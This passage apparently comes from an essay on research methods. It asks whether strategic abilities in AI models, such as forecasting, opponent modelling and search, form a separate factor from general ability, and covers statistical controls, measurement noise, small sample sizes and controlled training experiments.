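Researchers would then control for general ability, size and release date. If the correlations disappeared, that would favour the general ability hypothesis. If forecasting, opponent modelling and search still correlated with one another, that would favour a strategic factor. If only the forecasting tests still correlated with one another, that would show a much narrower forecasting factor. The bundle hypothesis predicts weak correlations between the parts before these controls are applied, even after correction for noise.

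*AGC-Bench* (2026) does something similar for creativity. One factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. After the researchers removed the part that fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) could predict, a single factor still accounted for 76.8 percent of the remaining variance among the 82 models with enough data. They conclude that creativity is not just fluid reasoning.

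This method can find a separate factor where none exists, because the measure of general ability is also noisy. Suppose two perfectly reliable strategic tests each correlate at 0.7 with general ability and have nothing else in common, so they correlate at 0.49. If the measure of general ability has a reliability of 0.6, holding it constant leaves a correlation of 0.28, which a researcher could easily mistake for a small strategic factor. Using several varied measures of general ability would reduce the problem, and a statistical model that estimates their reliability could correct for much of what remains.

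The small number of systems is a harder problem. With 19 systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be distinguishable from zero, while with 100 systems about 0.2 is enough. There aren't 100 leading models with independent origins, and ten versions of one model amount to little more than one data point. Researchers could train many small models on different data, but abilities that are separate in small models might not be separate in large ones.

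The complete games need a different analysis because the parts of strategy affect one another, as they did for the company that thought of plan A. Researchers would have to check whether particular combinations of scores, such as strong search with weak opponent modelling, predict results better than the total score does.

Even a clear pattern across systems wouldn't show how training one ability affects the others within a single model. To test this, researchers could start with identical copies of a model, train some on predicting opponents and others on programming, and give every copy all the tests. Strategy would be separately trainable in that model if each kind of training improved only its own group of abilities. If both kinds improved all the abilities, a developer who trained the model to program better would also make it better at strategy.
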